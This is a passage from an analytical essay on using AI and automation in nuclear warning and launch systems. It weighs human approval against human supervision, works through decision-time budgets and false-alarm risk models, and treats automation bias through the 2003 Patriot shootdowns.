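| Fire missile-defense interceptors | The interceptor launches | No | As defense, or as an attack if it misidentifies the missile | Highly automated air defenses in use |
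| Steer a nuclear-armed drone or torpedo | The craft continues its mission | Only if it can receive a recall signal | As a threat, or as an attack already under way | Russian torpedo; no nuclear-armed drone publicly known |
| Launch unless vetoed | The missiles launch | No | As blackmail beforehand, as war afterwards | No such system publicly known |

AI has advanced furthest in warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarizes a February 2025 workshop in Washington, attended by thirty specialists from government, universities and think tanks. The participants understood that AI was already part of the US system, mainly in early warning and signal processing. Much of this AI is older software that follows rules written by people.

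Newer programs learn from data. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi 2026) describes one that the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. It uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is a missile, so that operators see fewer false tracks. If such a program acted by default, a supervisor could review and cancel an alert it raised but might never learn about a track it rejected. Supervision therefore protects better against false alarms than against missed attacks, unless someone also reviews the rejected tracks.

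The wording of an alert matters too. The Soviet computer displayed “missile strike” to Petrov, although the satellite had measured only a flash. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a display showing only the flash would have made automation bias less likely. Petrov would then have had to take the extra step of interpreting the flash himself.

The same software can sometimes be set to work under any of the three arrangements. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, published *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request for software to combine data on space and missile threats. *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) presents the software as a tool for missile defense. The request allows at most five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, and the alerts must be able to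 support “analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows”. A government that bought such software could move its analysts from approving alerts to watching them without buying anything new.

Neuman's main example was communications. He said that in a war, signals would be going in a hundred directions, some of them compromised, and a human operator could not work out the safest route for an order. He wanted AI to choose the route and a human to make sure that the transmitted data were right, since AI is only as good as the data it receives. Both are possible if a person checks the order and software picks the route.

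Automation at this step goes back decades. Horowitz and colleagues describe a Strategic Air Command network from 1968 that needed a person to start it but could then transmit a launch order even if the command centers had since been destroyed. Such networks have caused little controversy, probably because routing software doesn't create orders. The risk is greater if the software can also hold back or alter a message, because a lost order would break the “always” half of the always/never rule and a forged one would break the “never” half.

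Missile targeting shows how much a default can matter when nobody is supervising. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. According to Horowitz and colleagues, American missiles were reportedly set to targets in the middle of the ocean, while Russian missiles reportedly returned to their wartime targets in the United States if they launched without a flight plan. An accidental American launch might therefore end in the sea, while an accidental Russian launch might start a nuclear war. Each country could reportedly retarget its missiles in about ten seconds, which must have made it easier for leaders to stop aiming them.

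Preparing strike options is the function closest to the president's own decision. General Cotton said in November 2024 that if the president asked for a plan, he would much rather answer in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. He added that Strategic Command would never have a machine like the one in the film *WarGames*, which nearly starts a nuclear war. Tools with a similar purpose are on the way for military commanders in general, including one that Tucker (2026) describes in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

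Mineiro was more cautious than Cotton about this function. She did not think AI should help generate the response to an attack, and said it could not replace rigorous planning. The workshop participants also counted planning, targeting and decision support among the riskier uses.

Interceptors are the best-known weapons that can work under human supervision. They also produced the best-known failure of supervision when the Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, although the operators formally had to approve each of those shots. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, consider weapons and defenses for the hypersonic age. They contrast "management by consent", in which the operator approves an action, with "management by exception", in which the operator steps in only when something looks wrong. Except when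 there is almost no time, they prefer consent because it keeps the operator mentally engaged.

They also describe supervision as a possible precautionary step toward weapons that act alone. The idea should worry anyone who sees supervision as a lasting compromise in nuclear command, though that is not their subject. After a machine has worked well for years without its supervisor intervening, a budget officer may ask why the supervisor is still needed.

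A nuclear-armed drone would be harder to supervise. Unlike a missile, it could patrol and return, and it could stay in the air for days, whereas B-2 bomber crews have flown at most about 40 hours. But there would be no one on board to physically prevent the use of the weapon. Control would depend on a radio link and on what the drone's software was programmed to do if that link was lost. Hackers could also break in through the link, but cutting it would make recall impossible. Horowitz and colleagues cite an American surveillance drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 as a reminder that fail-safe measures can fail.

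US generals have shown little enthusiasm for uncrewed nuclear bombers. The new B-21 bomber may be able to fly without a crew, but in 2016 the head of Global Strike Command said he liked “the man in the loop” very much, especially for nuclear missions. A Russian general said in 2012 that his country could have an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

Russia's Poseidon torpedo is closer to service. One Russian source suggests that it might use AI to avoid anti-submarine forces, although the naval analyst H. I. Sutton expects its route planning to be simple. There is no evidence that it can choose its own target. At its reported top speed, it would need more than a day and a half to reach New York. If it could receive a recall order, humans would have a very long time to veto the attack. Otherwise, it might arrive after the Russian and American governments had agreed to stop fighting.

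No government has announced a system that launches unless a person vetoes it. Even the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin proposed had no veto period. A system with a veto matters to the debate mainly as a warning about where supervision could lead if people extended it one function at a time.

### The case for letting machines act under supervision

Mineiro's main argument was that people would have longer to think about the consequences of a response if machines identified incoming missiles and plotted their paths. When officers do this work, the president has less time to decide. Machines are well suited to it because they are good at recognizing patterns and calculating trajectories.

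A second benefit is that machines might detect signals that people miss. Agahi points out that satellites, radars and other sources may collect more data than analysts can process in a crisis. Software could also monitor the sensors for readings that suggest a fault, although this would not have caught the chip that failed in 1980, which was in the communications equipment, not a sensor.

Horowitz and colleagues say that US officials worry most about a false alarm, whereas Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a real attack. They say this is partly why China is investing heavily in AI that would help its forces recognize and respond to a disarming strike. A government with that worry may accept the risk of letting a machine issue an alert that a supervisor can cancel, but not the risk of making the machine wait for approval.

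The strongest argument for having humans supervise automated functions, rather than approve each action, is that communications may be damaged. After the first explosions, there may be no one available to approve each change of route. Horowitz and colleagues imagine long-endurance drones that would replace lost satellites, and networks that would repair themselves after jamming or attack. Such networks would be useless when needed if they had to wait for human approval before making repairs.

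The people in the current system also make mistakes. Scharre reminded the audience that in 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear missiles for a day and a half, and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana before anybody realized they were gone. He meant this as evidence that the armed forces would mishandle AI. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, replied that an automatic reminder to count the weapons would have been welcome. Scharre accepted that simple checks like this could help.

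Officers often add that the country must not fall behind. Neuman said the United States would lose if it did not consider AI. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (2025) reports that Admiral Richard Correll, who took over Strategic Command from Cotton, has kept up the emphasis on technology. GovCIO Media & Research's *Stratcom Commander* quotes Correll as expecting a “possibly existential advantage” for the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly. This is the weakest of the arguments because it doesn't help anyone decide which functions to automate. A country could, for example, lead the world in AI for logistics and still require its officers to approve every missile warning.

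Most of these arguments support automation in general, but only some support dropping the approval step. Suppose, using invented figures, that officers now need eight minutes to assess a warning and software could do it in one. If an analyst then took two minutes to confirm the result, the president would still gain five of the seven minutes saved. A desire for speed therefore doesn't by itself justify moving the analyst from in the loop to on the loop. The case for doing so is much stronger for tasks that involve thousands of small choices, such as routing messages, where approving each one would take too long.

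### The case against

Scharre objected mainly that AI is too unreliable for a task with no tolerance for failure. He pointed to the lack of data on nuclear war and to systems that work well until conditions change. His claim that AI adapts terribly to novelty was about the systems of early 2025 and is somewhat weaker now. Better software would not resolve his other concern, that an AI system might earn its operators' trust by performing well for years in peacetime, then fail in the first real crisis, when they would be least suspicious of it.

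He also doubted that AI would give leaders more time. A president who received an algorithm's assessment might not know whether to believe it, and debating that could use up the time the algorithm had saved. Several people at the workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage faster decisions and speed up a conflict. The workshop report adds that governments can gain time in other ways, including changes in nuclear doctrine. A state that planned to ride out an attack before responding, for example, would gain far more time than any algorithm could provide.

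Responsibility is another difficulty. Mineiro said that the person who makes a decision remains accountable for it, and that everyone knows who holds authority over nuclear weapons. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether responsibility could always be traced if AI had contributed to the information behind a bad decision. Mineiro answered, “No. You would not.” This problem is worse for supervision than for approval, because an analyst who approves a warning leaves a record of having judged it, whereas a supervisor's silence could mean agreement, distraction or absence.

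The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) goes further and argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough. If leaders rely on AI assessments, or if AI has sped up events so much that they must rely on it, it is unclear what their control consists of. This is a fair criticism of both camps, because it applies whether the human approves actions or supervises them.

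Another problem is that rival governments can't see each other's human supervisors. Participants in the workshop thought that states might assume the worst, that an adversary had connected its early warning directly to automatic launch. For example, an adversary would know that a government has warning software, but not that three officers watch it around the clock.

The two debaters were closer in their closing remarks than their opening speeches suggested. Scharre accepted automated takeoffs and landings, AI in chip design, and computer vision that identifies an enemy's mobile missile launchers. He opposed using AI to predict a surprise attack, because nobody has data on what precedes one and the right answer depends on context. Mineiro wanted AI mostly in the early stages and thought it less suitable as the decision on a counterstrike approached. Scharre said that AI whose inner workings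 people truly understood would be a “gamechanger” and could change his mind, but he thought it was a long way off.

Experts still disagreed about the step between detecting a launch and deciding what it means, where Agahi also thinks AI may fall short. No official standard exists for settling this dispute. The workshop participants knew of no US guidance or measurements for judging a proposal to put AI into NC3, or for comparing it with a solution that doesn't use AI.

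### Would it help to separate reversible from irreversible actions?

One possible rule is that a machine may act under supervision if people can undo the action, and must otherwise wait for human approval. Scharre suggested a similar test when he asked, of any automated system that goes wrong, “how bad can it go” before a human has time to make an informed decision and intervene. The rule is sensible at the two ends of the list. It would let a machine choose a radio path under supervision, because a bad choice is usually easy to correct, but would require human approval to launch a land-based missile, because nobody can call it back.

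Reversibility is a less useful guide in the middle of the list. Firing an interceptor is irreversible, but most people accept some automation there because the alternative may be letting a warhead through. A missile warning is reversible because an officer can retract it, but a leader may already have acted on it. The workshop's summary lists early warning among the low-stakes uses of AI, apparently referring to older software that merges streams of data. But false data caused false missile warnings in 1979 and 1980, so it is hard to call any program low-stakes if its output reaches a command post unchecked.

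The rule can also miss dangers that don't come from malfunction. Software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images takes no physical action, and an analyst has time to correct its mistakes. Scharre called it a sensible application. But some of the experts at the workshop suspected that China was enlarging its arsenal because it feared for the survival of its forces. American AI that could find China's mobile missiles would add to that fear, and it would harm stability most if it worked perfectly.

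Alert levels are the hardest case for the rule that human supervision is enough when an action can be reversed. Suppose that software detects a possible attack and, unless an officer cancels within a few minutes, orders bomber crews to start their engines and mobile missiles to leave their bases. If the warning is false, commanders can send everyone home, as the Strategic Air Command did in 1980, so the rule would allow supervision alone. But the other side may have seen the missiles leave, and Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing to strike first can look much like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it expects.

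Something like this may have happened in November 1983, when NATO held a command exercise called Able Archer. Moscow allegedly put forces on higher readiness because it feared that the exercise was the beginning of a nuclear attack. A computer model had contributed to this fear. The KGB had built it to compare Soviet and American strength and determine when Soviet leaders would need to strike first, and intelligence officers tended to feed it reports that matched what the leadership already believed. The exercise was harmless and would have ended anyway, but Soviet leaders could not be sure of that at the time.

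A small calculation shows why being able to undo each step isn't enough. Let *q* be the probability that an alert on one side causes the other side to raise its own alert level. If *q* stays the same throughout, a single false alert leads on average to this many more:

*q* / (1 − *q*)

With *q* at 0.2, the average is a quarter of an alert and the episode usually ends by itself, but with *q* at 0.9 the average rises to nine. Each alert is reversible, but together they could bring two countries to the edge of war. In real crises *q* varies, and there is a limit to how alert forces can become. But *q* is probably highest when tension is already high, which is also when operators are most likely to switch warning software to its fastest setting.

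Requiring approval should lower *q*, because an officer who must decide to raise the alert has a reason to ask whether the other side is simply reacting. A supervisor with a few minutes to cancel has the same information but less time, and must override the machine to stop it. This suggests that the rule should instead test whether people can undo an action before anyone else responds to it, which depends on what the rival can see. Rerouting a message passes this test because the rival probably won't notice. Moving nuclear missiles fails because, although they can be moved back, the rival could see the move and respond first.

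Requiring approval would be a small disadvantage for the United States. In 1980 its officers got bomber crews to their aircraft within minutes without software giving the order, and its submarines at sea don't need to disperse. The disadvantage would be greater for a state that relies on mobile missiles and has little confidence in its early warning, because it would lose any missiles still in their garages when the warheads arrived. Such a state has the strongest reason to automate dispersal, and an adversary is also likely to watch its missile bases most closely for signs of movement.

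## How little time a human has to stop an automated action

A supervisor who can cancel an automated alert or launch still needs time to check whether the warning that triggered it is false. In a missile attack, that time is the missile's flight time minus the time taken by the sensors, the officers and the launch crews.

### A time budget for two kinds of missile

The most detailed public time budget is old and comes from *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis. The thesis follows a warning through the American system minute by minute, and the table gives its figures in minutes.

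| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine-launched missile |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 12 |
| Satellite detects the launch | −2 | −2 |
| Computers evaluate it | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Radar confirms it | −3 to −7 | −3 to −7 |
| NORAD assesses the threat | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Crews receive, authenticate and execute the order | −3 to −6 | −3 to −6 |
| Left for the president | 14 to 21 | 0 to 3 |

The wait for radar is often the longest step, because the missile has to fly into the radar's view. Officers hold most of their conferences during that wait, so the calls add only about half a minute if everyone agrees quickly. The three-minute estimate for execution holds only if nothing goes wrong. Marsh thinks six minutes is more realistic, since crews who received a real order might react with shock, confusion or denial.

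In the worst submarine case, the president's last chance to launch passes before NORAD finishes its assessment. To launch in time, the president would have to act on data from only one kind of sensor. A submarine that fired from closer to the coast, or on a flatter path, would leave even less time.

### Why published estimates differ

Other estimates for a land-based attack are much shorter. Blair told The Japan Times (2017) that the president would have at most 10 minutes, and said roughly six in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Brown and Lewis cite a maximum of 12 minutes in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, but Lewis gives the president two or three minutes at best in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*

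Some of the disagreement is about when a launch counts as complete. Brown and Lewis allow two minutes to launch a land-based missile and 12 to launch one from a submarine. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive has published, counted about seven minutes from the president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude. A planner who wants the missiles well clear of their silos before enemy warheads arrive will therefore set an earlier deadline for the president's decision than one who only wants the engines ignited by then.

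Analysts also start counting at different points. Marsh allows about a minute for the conference that brings in the president. Waking the president, connecting the advisers and explaining the options could easily take several more minutes, and some of the lower estimates probably account for that time.

Waiting for more evidence of an attack also shortens the time a president has to decide. In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) estimate that an American president would most likely have about 15 minutes after waiting for both satellite and radar warnings, or 20 when acting on either alone. A Russian president would most likely have 11 or 16 minutes, but none in either case if the missile came from a nearby submarine.

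Geography can reduce the available time further. According to The Independent, a ballistic missile from the Russian enclave of Kaliningrad would reach London in about six minutes.

None of these numbers comes from a real attack. An American president facing land-based missiles would probably have between a few minutes and a quarter of an hour. It is safer to assume the president would have no time if a submarine attacked Washington.

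### Hypersonic weapons and broken communications

Lowther and McGiffin estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch, which would leave no time to decide. In Marsh's timeline, six minutes is the earliest that NORAD could finish its assessment, and the crews would still need at least three more minutes.

A long-range glider such as Russia's Avangard takes at least as long to arrive as an ordinary missile, but it flies lower, so ground radar would detect it later. Marsh describes the same effect for ballistic missiles on flattened paths. A president who insisted on radar confirmation could have several fewer minutes to decide.

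Marsh's timeline also assumes that every communications line works until impact. An attacker could explode a warhead above the atmosphere to disrupt long-range radio, and Marsh estimates that this could happen about seven minutes after a submarine launch. For a missile that takes 12 minutes to arrive, the deadline would then move from nine minutes after launch to seven. NORAD would have finished its assessment by then only in the quickest cases.

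*Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Cefalu and colleagues, 2023) points out that a cyberattack could hide incoming missiles from the warning system, so that officers would start late and have less time to respond. Even an ordinary fault could be dangerous in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues quote Blair's account that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared to treat an unexplained sensor outage during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack. Such an outage could start the countdown to a decision while removing the data that would show the alarm was false.

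### The veto window in numbers

Suppose that officers take six minutes on average to resolve a false alarm, and that the times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few drag on. The chance of resolving one within *t* minutes is then

1 − exp(−*t*/6)

The table applies this to three veto windows. The last column assumes that someone wrongly approves one in ten of the alarms still unresolved at the deadline. All figures are illustrative.

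| Veto window | False alarm resolved in time | Action goes ahead under supervision | Action goes ahead if it needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 81% | 19% | 1.9% |
| 3 minutes | 39% | 61% | 6.1% |
| 1 minute | 15% | 85% | 8.5% |

A supervised system acts on every false alarm that its supervisors have not resolved by the deadline, whereas a system that needs prior approval acts only on those a human wrongly approves. Supervisors would need about 28 minutes to resolve 99 percent of false alarms, which is nearly the whole flight time of a land-based missile.

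Six minutes is a pessimistic estimate of the average time needed to resolve a false alarm. Barrett and colleagues use a range of one to six minutes for that average, with 3.5 as the most likely value. If the average is 3.5 minutes, a supervisor with a three-minute window would resolve 58 percent of false alarms in time, and if it is one minute, 95 percent. Broken communications reduce the time available. If the average is six minutes and the supervisor spends two of the three minutes restoring communications, the chance of resolving the alarm falls from 39 to 15 percent.

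The exponential curve is a guess. It implies that an alarm that has already lasted ten minutes is no harder to resolve than a new one, but it is probably harder, because officers resolve the easy cases early and the ones that remain look most like an attack. NORAD took about 15 minutes to resolve the alarm of June 3, 1980. The model also depends on the supervisor paying attention throughout.

A supervisor could avoid many of these launches by cancelling whenever there was doubt. But nearly every action would then depend on a person being convinced that the attack was real, so the arrangement would work like approval except when the supervisor was absent or cut off. Approval is also weaker when time is short. If the person approving feels bound to act before the missiles are lost, the one-in-ten figure could be far too low. If it rose to ten in ten, the two arrangements would give the same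 result.

### Models of war by false alarm

Several researchers have tried to use this kind of calculation to estimate the probability of nuclear war. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used NORAD's data on false alarms and assumed that both superpowers would adopt launch on warning in a serious crisis. They concluded that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises. They did not estimate how often such crises happen.

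Barrett and colleagues added that estimate, along with the chance that a leader would launch. They estimated the average annual probability of a US or Russian launch on a false alarm at 2 percent, or 1 percent if leaders would believe such an alarm only during a crisis. These figures are very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 0.02 to 7 percent in the main version of the model.

Marsh found a much lower risk of launching on a false alarm if the president waits for warnings from two kinds of sensor. If there is one false alarm a year and faults occur at random, two false alarms would overlap long enough to cause a launch only about once in 19,000 years. If the president is willing to act on one sensor, the lower limit on the time between such launches is one year.

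The models differ so widely partly because they count different events. In 1980, NORAD held 149 missile display conferences to evaluate possible threats, but only two of the more serious threat assessment conferences. Marsh objected to earlier work by Sennott and Crissey that counted missile display conferences as false alarms, because officers settle most of those cases by routine procedures. Barrett and colleagues also count them, reasoning that an unresolved one might be taken seriously in a crisis. A rate of 149 a year means about eight alarms in a 20-day crisis, while Marsh's rate of one a year means about a 5 percent chance of even one. Marsh's figure of 19,000 years also depends on the two sensors failing independently, and a single fault in the computers behind them could invalidate it.

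They also treat the human differently. Marsh complained that Sennott and Crissey made retaliation automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, which amounts to assuming that people are only on the loop. In the model by Barrett and colleagues, a leader must still decide to launch. But they had no crisis data on how leaders respond to such a warning, so they gave every launch probability from 0 to 100 percent equal weight, which averages 50 percent. For calmer times they had one case, a Norwegian research rocket that Russia mistook for a possible missile in 1995. Russia did not launch, and from that their formula gives an average launch probability of one in three. If leaders are much more reluctant to launch than these averages imply, the risk is much lower.

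The model is more useful for comparing policies than for predicting a war. Barrett and colleagues tested a policy in which both countries kept their missile submarines far enough from each other's coasts that the missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. The median annual risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 percent, and in the version where only crises are dangerous it fell from 0.3 to 0.03 percent. There were just as many false alarms, but officers had longer to resolve them. However, each side would have to believe the other's submarines had moved, and a state could exploit that belief to launch a surprise attack from close by.

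### Whether AI gives the time back

In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) shares Mineiro's hope that AI would leave leaders more time. Before the decision, software could speed up the satellite report, the computer evaluation and NORAD's assessment. These take about three minutes altogether in Marsh's figures, so speeding them up could save at most those three minutes. Software could not make a missile reach the radar's field of view any sooner.

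AI might do more good by helping officers recognize false alarms. Agahi suggests that software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles and check the result against other intelligence. If this cut the average time to resolve an alarm from six minutes to three, officers with a three-minute window would catch 63 percent of false alarms instead of 39 percent.

Planners could erase that gain by shortening the window. In the exponential model, only the ratio of the window to the average resolution time matters. If planners saw that officers had become twice as fast and cut the window to 90 seconds, the figure would return to 39 percent. They might do so because a rival had moved its submarines closer or automated its own response. Higgins warns that states could shorten their timelines in this way as they rush to automate, and recommends using AI to support decisions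 without necessarily speeding them up.

More data could also use up the time saved. Falcone and colleagues note that American officers now have to consider more nuclear-armed rivals and combine more radar and intelligence reports in the same few minutes. Falcone and colleagues expect machine learning to relieve some of this pressure. But an officer who can no longer see the raw sensor readings may take longer to dismiss a false alarm.

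Nobody has published measurements of how AI changes decision time in a real warning center, so both sides rely on reasoning. AI can probably save minutes at particular steps. Whether the president or the supervisor gets those minutes depends on the rules. A government that wants them spent on deliberation would have to set a minimum time for it and keep to that minimum even when a crisis made a shorter one tempting.

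### Giving up launch on warning

A larger change would be to remove the deadline. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) wanted the United States to give up launch on warning and build a command system that could survive an attack and still direct retaliation. The president would no longer have to decide before the warheads arrived and could wait for proof of an attack, as Yarynich wanted Soviet leaders to do. Carter administration officials similarly wrote that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

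Technicians could enforce an end to launch on warning by pinning open the missiles' safety switches, covering the silos with soil or storing the warheads elsewhere. US officials have objected that in a crisis both sides would hurry to make their forces ready again, and each might be tempted to strike before the other had finished. Brown and Lewis avoid this by leaving some forces on alert and changing the plans instead. The president would tell the military to prepare for retaliation over days, so that nobody had to respond to an attack immediately. A group of American and Russian generals also favored ending launch on warning. According to Common Dreams (2015), they replied to the objection by saying that the two sides would not race to put forces back on alert if neither needed to do so.

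The deterrence objection to giving up prompt launch is harder to answer. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, advises keeping the option. An attacker who knows that the United States might launch at once cannot count on destroying its missiles in their silos or killing its leaders before they act. If the United States gave up the option, an attacker would know that it no longer had to fear a prompt launch. The study adds that a president who doubts a warning can always choose to wait.

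Falcone and colleagues think the option of prompt launch does harm even when a president would prefer to wait, because having it creates pressure to decide in time to use it. They also cite MIT simulations in which hundreds of American land-based missiles survive a first strike. Chambers and colleagues themselves call US forces highly survivable and think a president is unlikely to face pressure to use them before losing them. If so, prompt launch adds little to the threat of retaliation, which submarines already make believable. The case for giving up prompt launch therefore seems stronger for the United States, provided that orders can still reach the submarines after an attack on Washington. Chambers and colleagues regard an attack on the national leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time, and they want better-protected communications whether or not prompt launch remains.

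A partial step would be to rule out prompt launch in response to one or a few missiles. This would give up almost no deterrence because, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out, pressure to "use or lose" the missiles arises only in a massive attack on nuclear forces. The rule would also cover false alarms like the one Petrov saw.

The objection is stronger for a state whose forces might not survive an attack. Russia has more reason than the United States to fear losing its land-based missiles, but launch on warning offers it little protection from submarines close to its coast, because its leaders may have no time to decide. Moving the submarines farther away would help Russia more than faster computers would.

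Falcone and colleagues support a compromise called "decide under attack", which they credit to the retired admiral James Winnefeld. After a warning, the president could order a delayed strike and cancel it if the warning proved false. The forces would carry out the order even if the president died or lost contact. This removes most of the time pressure, but it also puts the president on the loop once the order is given, because the launch goes ahead unless the president cancels it.

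If the delay were long enough, false alarms would rarely last longer than the veto window, so the main danger would be that a cancellation never arrived. Falcone and colleagues concede that an attacker might fake a convincing warning across several systems and then cut the president's communications, but argue that no bombs would have fallen after a false warning, so other lines of communication should still work. It would be safer to make the delayed order lapse unless nuclear explosions had occurred, a condition that Soviet engineers built into Perimeter.

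## Why people who supervise machines stop intervening

A veto window of any length protects nobody if the supervisor doesn't use it, and supervisors of automated systems sometimes fail to intervene even when they have the authority and equipment to do so. Part of the reason is automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. Much of the rest is the job itself, because supervising a machine gradually makes a person less able to intervene well.

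### How a supervisor becomes a bystander

Most of a supervisor's shift is uneventful. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited experiments suggesting that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Making a machine more reliable makes watching it harder, because the supervisor has less to see. Hawley recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that, after crews of the Patriot air defense system had shot down friendly aircraft, an American general described the problem as “23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic”.

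People also get worse at tasks they no longer perform. Bainbridge argued that supervisors, after long periods with little practice, usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than routine operation. In a warning center, analysts must be able to tell a false track from a real one, and they lose daily practice at this when software removes false tracks before they see them.

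Even a skilled supervisor may not know what is going on. Endsley and Kiris studied this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), using a navigation task in which an expert system helped people and then failed. Those who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. The researchers attributed the loss of understanding mainly to the shift from working out an answer to watching a machine produce one, and the loss was smaller when people kept more of the control. Horowitz and colleagues cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed everyone on board, as a related failure. The crew had manual control but did not understand how the aircraft's automation would respond.

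When an alarm sounds, the supervisor has to rebuild that understanding while time runs out. The machine's answer is already on the screen, and accepting it takes no effort. Horowitz and colleagues describe flight simulator experiments in which people with a very good but imperfect automated aid tended to make more mistakes. They missed problems the aid did not point out, and they followed the aid even when their training suggested the plane was in danger. Messmer adds that operators may lack the information as well as the time to challenge a neural network, because it is so hard to work out how the program reached its answer.

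Overruling the machine can also cost the supervisor more than following it. Someone who goes along with a false alarm can point to the procedure, while someone who cancels a genuine one has personally caused a disaster. Even Petrov, who was right, had to face an investigation. Suppose that a supervisor expects to suffer *K* times as much for wrongly cancelling as for wrongly going along. If the supervisor cared only about that, he or she would cancel only when the chance that the alarm was false exceeded

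*K* / (*K* + 1)

With *K* at 9, the supervisor would have to be more than 90 percent sure that an alarm was false before intervening. That is easy on a normal day, when almost every nuclear alarm is false. But in the severe crisis of the earlier illustration, an alarm from one sensor has only a 73 percent chance of being false, so this supervisor would let the action go ahead.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

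Patriot crews killed three friendly airmen in two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Official inquiries into the accidents describe in unusual detail how people worked with an automated weapon in combat.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot does not fire until an operator authorizes the shot, so the human is in the loop. Its automatic mode puts the human on the loop, because the system fires unless an operator stops it. An engineer told Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years, that the company had adapted the logic of the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American missile defense system of the early 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there were few friendly objects to mistake for targets, while Patriot works at lower altitudes, in crowded skies.

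When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It dropped that rule in the 1991 Gulf War because crews could not handle every step of an engagement with an Iraqi Scud missile quickly enough. Nothing went badly wrong, although Hawley heard of several near misses with friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army's satisfaction turned into complacency. He wrote a paper in 1992 warning against reliance on automatic mode, but could not persuade the officials responsible.

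The first accident happened early on March 23, 2003, local time, as a British Tornado descended toward its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically and got no reply. It had about a minute to decide whether to engage, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The crew fired, and both men in the Tornado died.

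The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many reasons why that symbol appeared. Patriot's computer identified missiles partly by their flight path, and its criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not only the kinds Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met those criteria. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without triggering a warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and saw little of the wider air picture.

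The crew's training made these faults more dangerous. The Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and it spent little time on how to recognize a false alarm. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

Commanders now wanted another check before the system fired. They left it in automatic mode but had the batteries keep their launchers on standby. The system had previously fired by default, but now no missile could leave until someone made a launcher ready.

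The new rule failed within two weeks. On April 2, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, “Bring your launchers to ready.” Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. When a launcher became ready, the system fired, destroying a US Navy F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

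US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a somewhat different account, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile, and the matching reports made the operators “increasingly confident” that they were right. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators also found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the published summary did not explain how.

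In both accounts, an order from the command post led to the launch, but they differ on whether the person who gave it meant to fire. Hawley's version is more specific and explains how a cautious order could kill someone, but it is one insider's account. Central Command's version matters for nuclear warning because in it three groups of people agreed with one another without judging independently. The batteries used the same kind of equipment, and each group had heard from the others.

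### Were the crews in the loop or on it?

Horowitz and colleagues write that humans were “in the loop” in both accidents and had final authority to fire, and Messmer also puts the operators in the loop. But the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, called the operating protocol “largely automatic”. FlightGlobal reported that the battery that hit the Tornado was in “autonomous mode”. The British inquiry used “autonomous” to mean that the battery was working without its normal links to headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

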